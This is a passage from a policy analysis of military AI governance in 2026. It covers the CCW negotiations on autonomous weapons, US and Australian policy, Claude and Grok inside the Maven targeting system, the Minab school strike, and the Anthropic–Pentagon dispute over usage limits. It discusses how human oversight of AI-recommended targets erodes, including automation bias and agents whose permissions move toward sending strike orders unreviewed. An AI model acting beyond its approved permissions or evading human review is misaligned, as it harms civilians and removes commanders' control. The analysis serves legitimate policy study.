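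The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. Its first aim is to adopt AI faster, partly by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and giving national security staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. It also keeps several ideas similar to the Declaration's. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and "controllable" means people can monitor a system and take corrective action. Officials must produce standard methods for testing. No company may materially modify a system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That clause is mainly meant to stop suppliers from interfering with operations, but it would also help with measure I, because the ministry would learn of an update in time to test it.

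The phrase "human judgment" is missing. The revised directive is instead supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which is a different requirement. A chain of command determines who has the authority to approve a strike, but a person with that authority may not exercise judgment. The officer in the 2018 US paper who presses the button by reflex may have full authority to do so.

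Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker testing and review could lead to attacks on American or allied troops as well as on civilians. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily tested weapon into causing such an incident on an ally's territory, hoping the ally would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego asked what would prevent this, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

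The Pentagon has meanwhile described the existing directive inaccurately. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, and it lets the department build autonomous weapons after review. The department also placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, not the software, consistent with the US position since 2018.

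The directive's definitions may change too. Just Security's article recommends tightening its existing terms, because people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably. CSIS would go further and treat the kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would be a large change for general-purpose AI, because software that finds and ranks targets for several weapons could then need the reviews that the directive now reserves for the weapons themselves.

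Other decisions have favoured faster and broader use. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies to let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This conflicts with measure H unless the department defines each use narrowly itself, because the contract no longer does so. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, so Congress may settle part of what the directive leaves open.

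At the end of September, Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. It is due to begin operating in October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement does not mention human judgement. That need not mean much, since a mission statement is not a safety policy, but there are now firm dates for setting up the command, while the update to the directive appears to be overdue.

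### Does it affect national policy?

Nobody checks whether states follow the Declaration. It has no inspectors, common reporting form or complaints procedure. Each government decides what counts as the "appropriate information" it promises to release, and the audits under measure F are internal. Citizens of an endorsing state could not tell from the text whether their army's vehicle software had ever passed a test. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged even Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the dangers, though it is much more detailed than the Declaration and applies to a single department. The organization did accept that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies.

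The Declaration's supporters can answer that it is meant to shape governments' own rules, which do bind their forces. Steene and Jenks call it a first step towards stronger norms. The best evidence of its influence on national rules comes from Australia. Australia's March 2026 policy settings, which officials must follow as departmental policy, list the Declaration among the commitments they implement. They also require AI to perform reliably "against well-defined use cases", which is close to the wording of measures H and I.

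It is less clear how much of this the Declaration caused. Australia had described control across the life cycle in 2019, four years before the Declaration. The measures were not new either. Steene and Jenks trace the one on bias to the Pentagon's earlier ethical principles and note its similarity to a NATO principle, so an ally could have found comparable ideas elsewhere. The Declaration most likely had a modest effect, giving officials in friendly countries an agreed starting point and a reason to finish their own policies. Evidence of a larger effect would be a state that had no such policy, endorsed the Declaration, and then wrote rules its armed forces disliked.

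The American record is a harder test because the United States wrote the text. When the White House ordered its main example of senior review rewritten in 90 days, it did not have to consult the other endorsing states or explain how the measures would be kept in place. This kind of commitment works while a government wants to keep it. That was enough for Australia to put the measures into national policy in 2026, but a minister who changes course could remove them the same way.

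## Life-cycle language in the draft CCW rules, 2022 to 2026

The United States published its Declaration outside the CCW, but it also worked with allies on texts for the GGE, where any party could block them. Those texts supplied much of the life-cycle language in the draft rules that the whole group negotiated from 2024 to 2026.

### The allies' papers of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). They built it largely from sentences the GGE had already agreed on and cited the earlier report after most of them, which made the paper awkward to reject.

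The sponsors repeated the 2019 guiding principles and attached twelve good practices to principle (c), on human–machine interaction. The practices include legal reviews, realistic testing, training, rules of engagement and the investigation of incidents. They add some of the content that critics had found missing from principle (c), but the paper says only that they "can" strengthen compliance with the law, so a state could adopt some and ignore the rest. The paper uses "must" mainly where the sponsors thought the law was already settled. For example, engineers must not design autonomous functions for attacks for which a human command would not be responsible.

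Seven months later the same states turned the principles into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which separate the duties by stage more clearly. Under Article 1, which covers design, states may develop an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects as the law requires. States should also test the weapon, review it and consider limits on its targets, running time and area. Under Articles 2 to 5, which cover use, a soldier may rely on the machine to pick targets if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they meet that standard may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

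Article 4 gives an unusually concrete list of what a commander should consider before releasing such a weapon, including how many civilians and how many lawful targets are likely to be in the area, and how well the system tells them apart. An invented example shows why a commander needs all three. Suppose the munition that searches a valley for radars recognises 95% of them and mistakes 2% of farm vehicles for radars. In a valley with ten radars and 50 farm vehicles, it would on average identify 9.5 radars and one vehicle as targets. With one radar and the same 50 vehicles, it would identify 0.95 radars and one vehicle, so a strike would be about as likely to hit a vehicle as a radar, even though the error rates are unchanged. Testers can measure those rates years earlier, but estimating how many radars and vehicles are present requires someone who knows the valley.

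Neither paper makes human control a separate requirement or sets a maximum time or area. Under Article 7, the draft articles do not create new legal obligations or permit departures from existing ones. The sponsors used "must" to mean that existing law already required something.

### The rolling text of December 2025

In 2023 the CCW parties told the GGE to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, responded with a working draft known as the rolling text, which he revised after each round of talks from 2024 on. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts and opens with a warning that no provision has consensus until the whole text does.

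The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The components can be physically separate, so a radar on one truck and a launcher on another could together be a single system, but it is less clear how far the description covers software that only proposes targets. A system still counts if a person set its target parameters or if its users only mean to destroy objects. The radar munition and the frigate's missile launcher both meet this description.

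The central requirement is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. The phrase resembles the British standard but adds "control", the word the United States had resisted since 2018. States should meet the requirement through several measures:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
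- Those responsible for its use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate it in time, "and/or" it destroys or disables itself.
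- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

These limits are close to those that critics of the life-cycle account wanted near the attack. They would improve the radar munition considerably, because planners would have to fix its area, flight time and number of strikes. But the "and/or" wording allows a state to fit a self-destruct timer instead of a recall link, and a timer would not help if the commander cancelled the flight that the munition was protecting.

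The fourth part applies before deployment and, where applicable, "throughout the entire life cycle". The table sorts the main duties by the strength of their wording.

| Wording | Duty | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| "It is prohibited" | To use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Use |
| States "shall refrain" | From making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Before use |
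| "is needed" | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Use |
| States "should" | Apply the limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and the other measures listed above | Use, though several depend on design |
| "must be taken into account" | All these prohibitions, requirements and measures | Design, development and use |
| States "should" | Review, test, train, reduce bias, and ensure human judgement and control across the life cycle | Whole life cycle |
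| States "must" | Ensure individual accountability, suppress violations, investigate incidents | Use and afterwards |

The draft rules thus use mandatory language mostly for a weapon's use and what follows it. They use "should" for the earlier stages, where the life-cycle account places much of human control, except in the clause on manufacture and the clause that requires states to take everything into account during design. A ministry can satisfy the design clause by showing that its engineers discussed a recall link and decided against it.

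The draft rules use "should" even for the legal review. The words "in addition to their legal obligations" preserve the existing duty under Article 36. For the United States, which does not accept that duty, "should" goes slightly beyond what it thinks the law requires.

States should also review any later modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This covers software updates, but someone needs test results to judge an update's impact before deciding whether to review it. A ministry can test its own engineers' updates, but not a company's update that it does not know about. The draft places no duty on the company. It encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews, but allows for commercial restrictions on proprietary information.

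### Is human control already the law?

The meaning of the draft's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", remained in dispute throughout 2025. Varella reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025) that delegates were still debating it in September. The United States objected that year that IHL does not require human control. If that is correct, a clause that calls control "needed" for lawful use creates a new rule while appearing to restate an existing one.

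The group returned to the point a year later. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the ICRC's delegate agreeing that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC said IHL does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a particular attack, because its rules oblige users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

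The ICRC thus concedes the American point about wording but disputes the substance. No IHL treaty contains an article on human control, but a commander cannot weigh expected civilian harm without some idea of what the weapon will do, and cannot keep the harm within that estimate if nothing limits the weapon. The ICRC seems to have the better argument. Its version is also more permissive than many campaigners would like, since a munition that nobody watches can meet the standard if the area is small enough and the commander knows the area well enough.

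A large group of states thought the draft was good enough to start treaty talks anyway. In September 2025, Brazil delivered a statement for 42 of them, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They called the rolling text a work in progress but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and said they were ready to move ahead within the CCW. By September 2026, more than 70 states took that view.

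The United Kingdom and Australia did not join the statement, although several of the draft's measures closely follow the papers they had sponsored. A government can support life-cycle measures as good practice without wanting a treaty that makes them mandatory.

### September 2026: one phrase reversed

The chair circulated a draft final report in July 2026, before the group's last session, which began on 31 August. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft as a basis for negotiations and described its contents. The draft's life-cycle section had become more demanding since December. It called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", and for the functions that pick and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also required traceability and explainability, which would be difficult to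 achieve with a very large neural network.

But the chair had already dropped the restriction to "military objects". The ICRC had wanted to limit these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military objective, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning is one only while it does so, and may be full of civilians by the time the weapon finds it. The ICRC asked the group to restore the limit and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft had never contained.

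During the session the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" seems to describe both nouns in the old order but clearly describes only judgement in the new one, so control might come from a timer, a geographical limit built into the software, or an approval procedure. Israel said the change mattered because readers might take the old phrase to mean continuous human control of the weapon while it operated, whereas people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate.

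Earlier the same day Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the draft also made clear that humans exercise the control. The British delegate supported the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that IHL compliance may require, and that focusing narrowly on a single point in the life cycle would miss the systems of governance around it. For Britain, the judgement that applies the law has to stay human.

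The draft also said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", a phrase that sums up the life-cycle account. Canada read indirect control as including actions taken before an attack. Bangladesh worried that the phrase would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural. Singapore, by contrast, objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It pointed out that in air defence a person has seconds and could not intervene meaningfully.

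Singapore is right about air defence, and a rule written for every weapon has to allow for it. But if the rule makes that allowance everywhere, the same wording also covers the munition over the valley, where a person would have had an hour and twenty minutes to act on the news that the flight was cancelled.

Delegates also disagreed about whether a state had to apply all the measures on targets, time, area and deactivation. Canada did not see them as existing obligations or think they all had to apply together, since the right combination depends on the context. The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, even if the details vary. It noted that the measures required little, since the draft set no maximum area or duration and two of the measures required only that a user *can* do certain things. It also asked to restore the limit on the number of engagements.

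Canada's reading is easier to defend as a description of current law, because no treaty contains this list. But it leaves the draft with little force. A planner could limit the munition's area but not its flight time and still claim to have followed the text, even though nobody can foresee who will be in the valley next week.

### What the final report kept and cut

On Thursday 3 September the chair presented a revised draft, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. He had removed the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected its "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. He had also softened a life-cycle clause. In December, states were to ensure that users understood a weapon's capabilities and limits, but the revised draft required only that these *could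 be* understood, because actual understanding is hard to guarantee. The change is realistic, but a state could meet the new wording by providing a good manual, even if nobody read it.

Most of the delegations that spoke first, including Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, were willing to accept this version. Switzerland called it a possible "landing zone" and the minimum needed to move forward. It warned that further deletions, which came the next day, could endanger the whole package.

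谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays the *Washington Post*'s account of the deletions, which is based on documents and three informed people. American and Russian diplomats pushed the deletions through in a closed meeting, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that this happened in the last 15 hours of the talks. The diplomats removed the requirement that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, the reference to ethical considerations, and the human review, before a strike, of targets identified by an AI system. The following week, Austria complained to the other parties that a few delegations had introduced last-minute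 changes, some of them fundamental.

The chair summarised the remaining elements for the same meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the conference's preparatory committee, records him listing a definition, prohibitions based on IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement with measures to apply it, steps to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle, and provisions on accountability.

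| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed by the chair |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Removed before the session |
| Predictability and reliability | Absent, then added by July 2026 | Removed on the last day |
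| Ethical considerations | Commanders give them due regard | Removed on the last day |
| Life-cycle measures | States should ensure that users understand the weapon | Kept, but its effects need only be understandable |

The report therefore kept more of the life-cycle structure than of its contents. States still have to test weapons, but the report no longer names the qualities that the tests should establish. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate partly covers this omission, but it is of little use to testers, who need to know whether a munition is good enough before anyone has chosen a battlefield.

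The removal of "reliable" is particularly odd for the United States, which three years earlier had co-sponsored the draft articles, under which an autonomous weapon "needs to perform with adequate reliability". Washington may object less to the idea than to having it in a text that other states want to turn into a treaty.

The definition fared better. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. A supplier therefore cannot take a system outside the definition by showing that it built the parts for civilian work. A weapon also falls within the definition if people give it only a class of targets, such as "mobile radars", and leave it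 to select among them, but not if they have selected a specific group themselves, such as one particular formation.

Türkiye then put on record how it read the rest. It said that every "must" reflected existing obligations and bound each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. It listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those using "must", so the wording of that duty had apparently changed from "should", though the change may mean little given this reservation. Türkiye also said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, and that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

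That last reservation is directly relevant to weapons that contain a company's model. A state that reads the report as Türkiye does can accept all the life-cycle measures and still have no claim to the evidence those measures depend on.

The GGE adopted the report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September. The chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline while formally ending on the same day, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to begin negotiations. The GGE recommended only that the coming review conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later talks, and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

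### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, but Russia immediately delayed it by blocking the agenda. A clear majority of states wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

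The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. It had told the preparatory committee in September that human control is important for compliance, but that each state should decide its forms and methods. On that view, states could agree in an international text that control is necessary, but each would define for itself what control consists of.

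Løvold followed the drafting through the last two days. By Thursday evening the key words of the majority's proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday delegates tried a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

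The GGE now has 2027 and 2028 to do this. Once the drafting is finished, the parties will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any one of them can block the decision. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold thinks that states serious about such rules will have to negotiate them elsewhere.

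The Swiss view has some merit, because the parties have never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more than the verb. The mandate no longer provides for any limit on what a weapon may do or where, and the easiest text to agree on would be a list of reviews, tests and training much like the one the six allies offered in 2022. Russia and the United States could accept such a list if each state chose how to apply it. Until at least 2028, the detailed duties will come from national documents such as JSP 936, the Australian settings and Directive 3000.09, which each government can rewrite on its own.

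## Claude in the Maven targeting system

The Geneva talks concern weapons that attack without further human intervention, but in the best-documented military use of a general-purpose model, people decide whether to strike. The model is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and it became part of Maven, a system that proposes targets. The United States relied heavily on Maven in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and on the first day American missiles hit a primary school. No public evidence shows that Claude caused the strike, but the case is a good test of which texts apply when software helps to choose targets and a person approves them.

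### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public description of the resulting platform, the Maven Smart System. The platform combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it with 179 data sources.

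Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets. The user can select a target, compare the weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

On the first day of the war on Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS estimates that this was ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

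### Claude's part in it

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, where no other leading AI company had yet deployed a model. Palantir's software lets Maven's users question a language model about documents they upload, set up assistants with access to tools, and build new functions without writing code.

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000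 targets on the first day, but this probably attributes the whole system's work to Claude alone.

The narrower accounts are more specific and seem more reliable. But a summary can easily become a recommendation. If an analyst asks which ten radar stations matter most and the model produces a list from the files, that list is a recommendation, regardless of how the software labels it.

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a court that Maven also contained a version of xAI's Grok to support missions "including targeting", according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). Claude's future in Maven has been uncertain since Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms.

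### The strike on Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to 175.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. The school was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The investigation also found that military data systems did not communicate with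 each other.

Officials have explained the causes only to journalists. In March they said human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance, and said reviewers would normally have checked such a site again in the day or two before the strike.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven did have a part in the attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

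These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong record uncorrected, Maven passed it on, and other people accepted it. Claude has no role in either account, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot like Claude had apparently not been decisive in selecting the target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. His answer illustrates how little a developer may know about its model's classified use.

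The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections, which were held earlier that month. By early July the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026), although the military had evidence almost immediately that the missiles had struck the school's site.

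### Many checks, one record

In CENTCOM's targeting process, as Defense One outlines it, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. If the database lists a school as a naval facility, the school will probably be missing from the no-strike list too, and the lawyer has no reason to object. The safeguards then fail together, as in the Australian example of the munition that nobody had tested in rain.

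A check that used other evidence could have caught the mistake. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers can, and a simple internet search would have been enough to catch it. This is plausible only if someone tasks the AI with looking for reasons not to strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them. A ministry decides whether to ask for them in the first phase of the life cycle, when it settles what it needs.

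Defense One concludes that the speed of targeting overwhelmed the people verifying targets. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the record had been wrong for at least nine years and officials had plenty of time to correct it before the war. Speed matters more for the final check before a strike. Giving each of 1,000 targets a fresh 30-minute check against independent sources would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working one 12-hour shift. An organisation that can replace 2,000 staff with 20 has enough people to do this, but its commanders have to choose to assign some of the freed staff to checking.

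### Which texts cover a system that recommends targets

The CCW draft covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks. Maven appears to fall outside it because its users select the targets and order the strikes. Boulanin and colleagues' warning about operators who rubber-stamp a list suggests an argument for including Maven, but the draft has no test of how careful an approval must be to count. The provision that came closest to covering Maven, which American and Russian diplomats had removed on the last day of the September talks, was for human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. Even that review would have achieved little at Minab if the reviewers had consulted the same record.

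International humanitarian law applies whatever software the attacker uses. Those who planned the strike had to do everything feasible to verify the target. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The Political Declaration clearly covers Maven because it applies to any military AI, including software that recommends decisions. Its measure on training staff to resist automation bias addresses the excessive trust that Bloomberg's sources described. Under its measure on testing, the Pentagon should have tested Maven on outdated records as well as on clear pictures of tanks, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

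Australia's 2026 settings would also cover an Australian version of Maven, including any frontier model inside it. An Accountable Officer would have to answer for the system and choose how people control it. The Strategist warns that people using such systems drift from assessing evidence to confirming a recommendation. It proposes thresholds at which the software must wait for human review, and a way to audit important decisions that people make with AI. The settings would allow the officer to adopt such thresholds but would not require it.

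Britain's promise not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, and its 2022 standard as it applies to weapons, cover systems that identify, select and attack targets, so neither applies to a system that only makes recommendations. But JSP 936 governs the Ministry of Defence's AI generally, including decision-support tools. Under it, British staff would have to set out where people exercise context-appropriate involvement in each agreed use of the system, and who is accountable.

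| Text | Does it cover a system that recommends targets? | Closest duty to the failures reported at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| CCW elements, September 2026 | Apparently not, if a person selects the target and orders the strike | None specific to recommendations |
| Political Declaration | Yes, but it is not binding | Train users to resist automation bias |
| Australia's 2026 settings | Yes, including frontier models | A named officer answers for the system and its known limits |
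| UK policy on autonomous weapons | No | None |
| UK directive JSP 936 | Yes | State where people are involved, and who is accountable |

The data rules in the texts that do apply mostly cover what developers use to build and test a system. The faulty data at Minab was a target database entry that people had made long before any language model processed it. A ministry could document the origin of every training image and still give the finished system outdated target data.

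### Does a general-purpose model need an Article 36 review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review a "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the protocol does not define those terms. Lawyers generally take "means" to include the tools of war and "methods" to be the ways of using them. The duty binds Australia and the United Kingdom, which are parties to the protocol, but not the United States.

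The case against a weapons review of a model such as Claude is that the model cannot damage anything by itself, and the missile that does the damage has had its own review. Commanders also use maps, radios and spreadsheets to choose targets, and these are not reviewed as weapons. In addition, a model that writes letters, computer code and intelligence summaries has no single normal use for a reviewer to assess. On this view, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already govern each strike, so reviewing the software would add paperwork but no new legal constraints.

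The case for a review is that the drafters went beyond the word "weapon". If engineers put target-recognition software in a missile, lawyers review it as part of the missile. It would be odd if the engineers could avoid that review by moving the same software to a server and having a person press a button. A system that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 also changes how an army fights, so it can fairly be called a new method. Without a review, the system may face no legal check before its first use in war, since the CCW draft does not cover it either.

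Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. The model alone is a poor subject for a review. It is better to review the whole system in a defined role, including the model's data, tools, instructions and users. A sensible threshold for review would be whether the system's output normally affects what the forces attack. Maven meets that threshold, while payroll software does not. A program that summarises target files probably meets it too, because a summary that omits the date of the last satellite picture can determine whether a reviewer asks for a new one.

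A review on these lines would let lawyers ask how old a record may be before the system flags it, how long users have to decide on a recommendation, and how often they reject one. It would also treat replacing Claude with Grok as a modification of the system. Under the ICRC's test, a modification requires a new review if it changes the system's function or effects. A ministry could find out whether Grok did so only by trying it in that role.

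The law is not settled on this point. Australia requires staff to seek advice on whether a review is necessary, which leaves the answer to the lawyer they consult. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring software like Maven under the Pentagon's own reviews, but the Pentagon has not adopted the proposal.

### From recommending to acting

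An agent's role depends partly on its permissions, the settings that determine which tools it can use and whether a person has to approve each step. The table shows five settings for an imaginary agent in a system like Maven, with the same model in every row.

| Permission | What the agent does | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searches files and summarises them | Choosing the target, planning and ordering the strike |
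| Propose | Adds targets to a ranked list | Choosing from the list, planning and ordering the strike |
| Prepare | Picks a target and a weapon, and drafts the order | Approving the order |
| Act unless stopped | Sends the order after 60 seconds | Noticing a mistake in time |
| Act | Sends the order at once | Setting the limits beforehand |

There is no public evidence that anyone has given Claude or Grok the last two permissions. Defense One writes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, although Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule. Granting the permissions would take little technical change, however, because Maven's users already order strikes from the same program they use to consult the model. At the pace of the first day in Iran, a supervisor under the fourth setting would face a new order about every 86 seconds.

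If the agent's order went straight to a launcher, the CCW definition would apply at the fifth setting and probably at the fourth. If it went to a ship whose crew typed in the coordinates and fired, an operator would still have intervened, so a state could argue that the system was not an autonomous weapon, even though the crew might know only the target's location. The definition also depends on what a system *can* do, so critics could argue that an agent already meets it at the third setting if an administrator needs only to switch off the approval step. The British government objected to definitions of this sort because they ignore the controls on a system.

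The national rules would apply sooner. In Britain, the move from "propose" to "prepare" should lead staff to re-examine human involvement, because the context of use has changed. In Australia, the move would change the control model that the Accountable Officer answers for. Under the Political Declaration, the agent would have a new use that testers had not covered. The White House's June 2026 memorandum bars a company from materially modifying a system without government approval, but would not stop a headquarters from changing the permission itself.

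All these rules depend on someone recognising the new permission as a change. When a ministry buys a new missile, the purchase prompts testing and legal review. With tools that let users build and release functions without writing code, a staff officer might take only an afternoon to change what an agent may do, with no purchase to prompt a review. An agent can also move towards the last row without any change to its settings, if the people approving its orders gradually stop reading them.

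## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An agent that sends strike orders by itself is close to what Anthropic tried to forbid by contract. From late 2025 the company and the Pentagon argued over whether a supplier may set such a limit, and by September 2026 two courts had reached opposite conclusions about how the government punished Anthropic for trying. In the life-cycle account, design decisions are part of the human control over a weapon. Anthropic made those decisions for Claude, and the government came to treat the company's influence as a danger.

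### From a usage policy to a blacklist

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest record and sets out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with a version of Claude for national security work and loosened its usage policy for that work. The policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Nobody objected at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

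That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum that directed officials to put "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. The directive appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

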